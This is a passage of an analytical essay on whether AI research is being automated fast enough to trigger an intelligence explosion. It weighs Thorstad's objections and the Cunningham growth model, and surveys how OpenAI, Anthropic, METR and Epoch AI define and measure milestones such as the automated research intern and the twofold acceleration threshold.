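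This argument is persuasive if usefulness rises steadily with ability, but it fails if a nearly complete system is almost worthless, like an aircraft with nearly enough lift. The partial-automation formula allows both cases. If AI is ten times faster than people, each newly automated task adds a moderate amount, which supports Christiano's view. If AI is a thousand times faster and only one task is left to automate, the first company to automate it could pull far ahead of a rival that has automated 99% of the work, which supports Yudkowsky's.

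In the growth model, an explosion can start gradually. In the top row of the table, each doubling is only somewhat quicker than the last, yet S grows a thousandfold in a little over three years. A gradualist could accept that row in full. In that case, there would be an intelligence explosion but no particular machine that began it. If Yudkowsky is right, historians will be able to name such a machine, but they will choose it for its effect on AI development, whether or not it met anyone's definition of AGI.

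### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, whether sudden or gradual. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

He first argues that growth so fast and sustained would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to be about 11 billion by 2100.

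Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence weak by this standard. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. This second criticism is weaker against the restatement, which can use design ability instead of intelligence.

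Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research became 18 times less productive over that period, so keeping that pace took far more effort.

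Falling productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration. The growth model already allows for it, since b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The objection shows that b is above zero, but an explosion requires only that a be larger than b. The chip figures suggest that it can be. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If 18 times the effort sustained that pace, b was about a fifth of a. This is a rough calculation about hardware, and the figure for AI software could be quite different.

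Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks fits the partial-automation formula. He points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This is correct if the nine-tenths is a share of the time the process takes. Defenders can reply that AI systems would work on the remaining tenth too, which is plausible for a slow piece of software but less so for mining materials or building a power station. A tenfold limit would also allow a decade's research in a year.

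He also expects physical limits to slow growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to them. Both can be right, since growth could go far beyond human ability and still stop. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could first use up the improvements available in software and existing computers, which need no new factory.

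Thorstad's last objection is the most important for the growth model. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. This casts doubt on the assumption that R is proportional to S. If research effort rises only with the logarithm of S, growth eventually slows for any b above zero, however large a is.

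A defender can answer that more research effort doesn't have to come from more intelligent researchers. If better software halves the computation needed to run an AI, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and R doubles although no copy is more intelligent. But copies of the same system are likely to overlook the same things, and they compete for the chips that their experiments need. Both problems reduce a, which could bring it below b.

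Thorstad makes a strong case against the claim he sets out to refute, which requires high returns to last through many orders of magnitude of improvement, but his case is much weaker against a short burst of rapid progress. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A tenfold speed-up that lasted three years would produce thirty years' worth of AI research at the present pace, even if growth then levelled off.

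## Measured automation of AI research

If a burst of progress depends on AI systems taking over AI research, forecasters can watch for that directly, without deciding which machine is the first AGI. Several groups have therefore replaced AGI with narrower milestones, and AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how close those milestones are.

### Milestones that avoid the word

To count as Recursive AI, an AI must do all AI research and development without people and produce "markedly more advanced" AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think Recursive AI could come before or after AGI.

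The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a less demanding milestone called the automated coder, a system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. People might still choose the experiments and interpret the results.

OpenAI has two milestones of its own. The first is an automated research intern that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached this stage, though "people still set our research priorities". The second is an automated AI researcher, planned for March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI describing a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

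Anthropic's milestone is a pace of AI progress rather than a kind of machine. The company sets this threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

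| Milestone | What it requires | Latest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction | OpenAI announced it in September 2026 |
| Automated coder | replaces all the programmers at a leading AI company | a forecasting milestone |
| Automated AI researcher | advances AI research itself | OpenAI's target is March 2028 |
| Recursive AI | does all AI research and development without human input | Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not got this far |
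| Twofold acceleration | AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this, based on expected models |

These milestones don't form a single sequence. A good intern might double the pace of research if it did the work that was holding everyone else up, while an automated coder might not if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

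They are clearer than AGI in one important respect, because they concern a single field of work. Nobody can list every mental task that people do, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has drafted a list for AI research. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Epoch AI calls this a first attempt and has asked readers to point out missing tasks. The comparison is also narrower, because it is with AI researchers rather than adults in general.

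The phrase "without human input" is less clear. Suppose a system designs, trains and tests its successor, but a manager approves the computing budget and chooses which of three finished versions to keep. A strict reader could count those decisions as human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which also doesn't settle whether such decisions are allowed.

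A company might also keep people in charge for safety or legal reasons after it no longer needed them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes automation from "automatability". Research is automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost, whether or not anyone has replaced the researchers. Automatability is a better measure of what AI can do, but it is harder to check, because counting the people who still work at the company isn't enough.

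### Interns and researchers

"Under human direction" also sets no obvious limit on how much help the system can receive. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too. However, the definition covers both an intern who needs one hint a day and one who needs a hint every ten minutes, even though the first is much more useful.

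Anthropic separates engineering, such as writing code and supervising a training run, from research, which includes deciding what to do. An outside experiment suggests that AI systems were considerably better at engineering than at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

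Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and both companies have since built stronger models. But the experiment shows why a milestone must specify who judges the outcome. An agent that writes working code, runs experiments and produces a complete paper has automated research if the milestone requires only finished papers, but not if other researchers must also find the conclusions worth accepting.

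OpenAI's definition of an intern avoids some of this difficulty by including only well-defined tasks, but the difficulty would still apply to its automated researcher. A system could "further progress" by finding a setting that makes training 1% cheaper or by inventing a new kind of network, and OpenAI will decide which of these is enough. An expert panel was once supposed to verify a declaration of AGI, but there is no equivalent for this decision.

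### Time horizons

METR's time horizons offer a more objective way to define "a few days' work". A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Task length is how long the task takes a person, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in far less time.

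Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours in spring 2026, which METR described as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the results do not show where its success rate would fall to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on a few results on the longest tasks. Models with horizons of 40 and 200 hours might be almost indistinguishable.

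Success at 50% is also a generous standard. Mythos's 16-hour horizon at that level is two working days, which is close to "a few days' work", but METR's figure at 80% reliability was only 3.1 hours, less than half a working day. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have horizons of less than four hours even at 50%, well short of OpenAI's intern. GPT-6 Astra came out three days before OpenAI's announcement, so it is the only one of the three test systems that could plausibly qualify.

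Forecasters can turn time horizons into dates by choosing the horizon an automated researcher would need and extending the trend. In METR's figures, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. Five doublings from 16 hours in spring 2026 would give 512 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work. Models would reach that in late 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2029 at the slower one.

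A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers states that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

Forecasters choose the required horizon by judgment, and changing it changes the date they predict. If a forecaster lowers the requirement from 2,000 hours, about a working year, to 500, the predicted date moves two doublings earlier. At four months per doubling, that is eight months, even with no change in AI progress. The AI Futures Project has moved one of its own dates by changing the horizon it requires. Readers who saw only the new date could mistake the change of criterion for news about the technology. Because the project states the horizon as a number, readers who check it can separate the two effects, which they could not do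 if a forecaster changed their definition of "AGI" without saying so.

### How much research Claude leads

Companies can also look at the work itself. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

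- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

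IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That risk is worth taking seriously, since an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human graders did. The difference between "close direction" and "supervision" is also a matter of degree, because a researcher who reads every change and occasionally asks for another could be doing either.

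The percentage also depends on how the work is divided. Suppose a person decides which training method to try, and Claude does nine steps of coding and testing. If this counts as one task, a rater might say Claude collaborated rather than led, so Claude led 0% of the work. If it counts as ten tasks of equal weight, Claude led 90%. Counting tasks this way also gives no extra weight to the person's decision, even though the other nine steps depend on it.

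The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the improvement in Claude's abilities. A task counts toward the figure only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so if many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4. Applying the same scale in the same way every few months would still give useful evidence of a trend.

Gary Marcus had a more basic objection to Anthropic's earlier evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that he called *When AI builds itself* a "bait and switch" because it showed people using AI to write code faster rather than a system improving itself. That is a fair description of the evidence, and Anthropic said in the same article that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement. But the objection matters less if AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct it.

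### Whether the pace has doubled

Automating a large share of the work may not speed up progress much. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the partial-automation formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times, assuming that the 26% is a share of working time. Anthropic's 26% figure is therefore consistent with the conclusion in its August risk report that it had not reached the twofold threshold.

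To test that conclusion, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The main evidence was a combined benchmark score for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* and The Indian Express all report that the result varies with the method.

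| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, and probably between 1.3 and 3 |

Including unreleased models makes a large difference. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so Lorica doubts how far the result applies to messier work.

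"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale, just as Chalmers's self-amplifying capacities do. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two and then four in successive years, the pace is constant in doublings but has doubled in hours gained. Anthropic's threshold refers to "overall capabilities", so two analysts could use the same results and reach opposite conclusions.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. The threshold is therefore met if the pace only has to roughly double with AI as the main cause, but not if AI alone must double it.

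In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated a much larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. But the two figures may still be compatible. A twelvefold gain on tasks that used to fill half of the working time would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast. The remaining work then limits the overall speed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code had already become such a limit.

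Within a week, different people had applied the threshold and reached different answers:

- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.
- On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from its report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.
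- On 9 November, Anthropic's documentation for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, stated that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The policy allows this by including what Anthropic "expects". That makes sense for a safety rule, since a company that waited for proof might prepare too late. It is less helpful for dating an event, because the threshold can be met before the relevant models exist.

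These disagreements resemble the ones about AGI but are much smaller. The disputed dates are a few months apart, while estimates of when AGI arrives range from "already here" to the next century. The parties also agree on what evidence would help, such as another year of benchmark scores. The threshold also has practical consequences. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches it, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

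The larger difficulty is access to the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the cause of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the public evidence will get worse as automation becomes more effective, because the details will be more useful to competitors.

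*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise finds existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and notes that it comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Sarma and colleagues consider this automation the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but expect companies to be reluctant to publish figures on it unless their rivals do. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has since published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time, and has asked others to do the same. Perplexity figures would make it simpler to compare the pace of progress, but could not show how much of that progress was due to AI.

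### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the pace of research can double without continuing to accelerate. For example, a company that gives its researchers a much better tool may work twice as fast as before and then stay at that speed.

Cunningham and colleagues call the stronger condition self-sustaining acceleration. It holds if AI systems are enough to make progress speed up while the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. They find that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, sometimes for any technology that contributes to its own improvement and sometimes only for one that has fully automated the process. By their definition, full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because diminishing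 returns can outweigh its effect.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable models, which help to find improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if:

u + v × w > 1

- u is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms get 1% better, leaving aside any help from AI.
- v is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when models become 1% more capable.
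- w is the percentage rise in models' capabilities when algorithms get 1% better.

Suppose u is 0.4 and w is 0.5. If v is 1, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If v is 2, the total is 1.4 and growth speeds up.

To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at 9% per point, and about 4 at 15%.

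This suggests that AI was speeding up research in September 2026 but the process was not yet self-sustaining. The estimate is rough. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, a kind of evidence METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising. METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the following year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

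An acceleration can also be temporary. If training a model requires two processes that cost $50 each, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total falls from $100 to about $50 and then barely changes until AI makes the other process cheaper too. Similarly, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and an observer in the middle of one could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

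### Whether general ability still matters

In *AGI is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AGI as a turning point. In their view, no level of AI ability brings sudden effects, unlike a successful atomic bomb test, which is easy to observe and has immediate consequences. A declaration of AGI therefore would not help businesses or governments decide what to do. The economic impact depends on how companies adopt the technology, which usually takes decades.

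Their argument about adoption is weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators, and Anthropic's index rose to 26% in six months. But their doubts that there will be a recognisable moment also apply to the narrower milestones. The twofold threshold was about as precise as such a policy is likely to be, and informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it in July, in November or not yet.

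A serious counterargument is that the narrower milestones may require nearly as broad a range of abilities as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts. A researcher on a long project has to remember what failed months ago, read graphs, notice when a result looks too good, and persuade colleagues to give up scarce computing time. If a system needs nearly every human mental ability to do all of this, then Recursive AI cannot arrive much before AGI, and a test of general ability would give good warning of Recursive AI.

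The evidence so far suggests that whether AI needs general ability to speed up AI research depends on how much of the work it has to take over. Models with obvious weaknesses have already helped to speed up research at Anthropic, because people supply what the models lack. METR made the same point in its May review, when it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A general threshold is therefore a poor warning of the early stages. It may be a better warning of the last stage, because people cannot make up for a missing ability once they have left the process. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents completed the engineering but did not produce research that other scientists would accept, which is consistent with this.

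Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, in which AI becomes extremely good at the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms but not at the "broad" ones that most work requires. Programs can check automatically whether an algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems almost without limit, while it may take years to learn whether a business decision or legal strategy was good. AI research could then accelerate sharply with little effect on the wider economy. Forecasters would miss the acceleration if they tracked only broad ability, and might wrongly expect AI to automate most other jobs too if they tracked only AI research.
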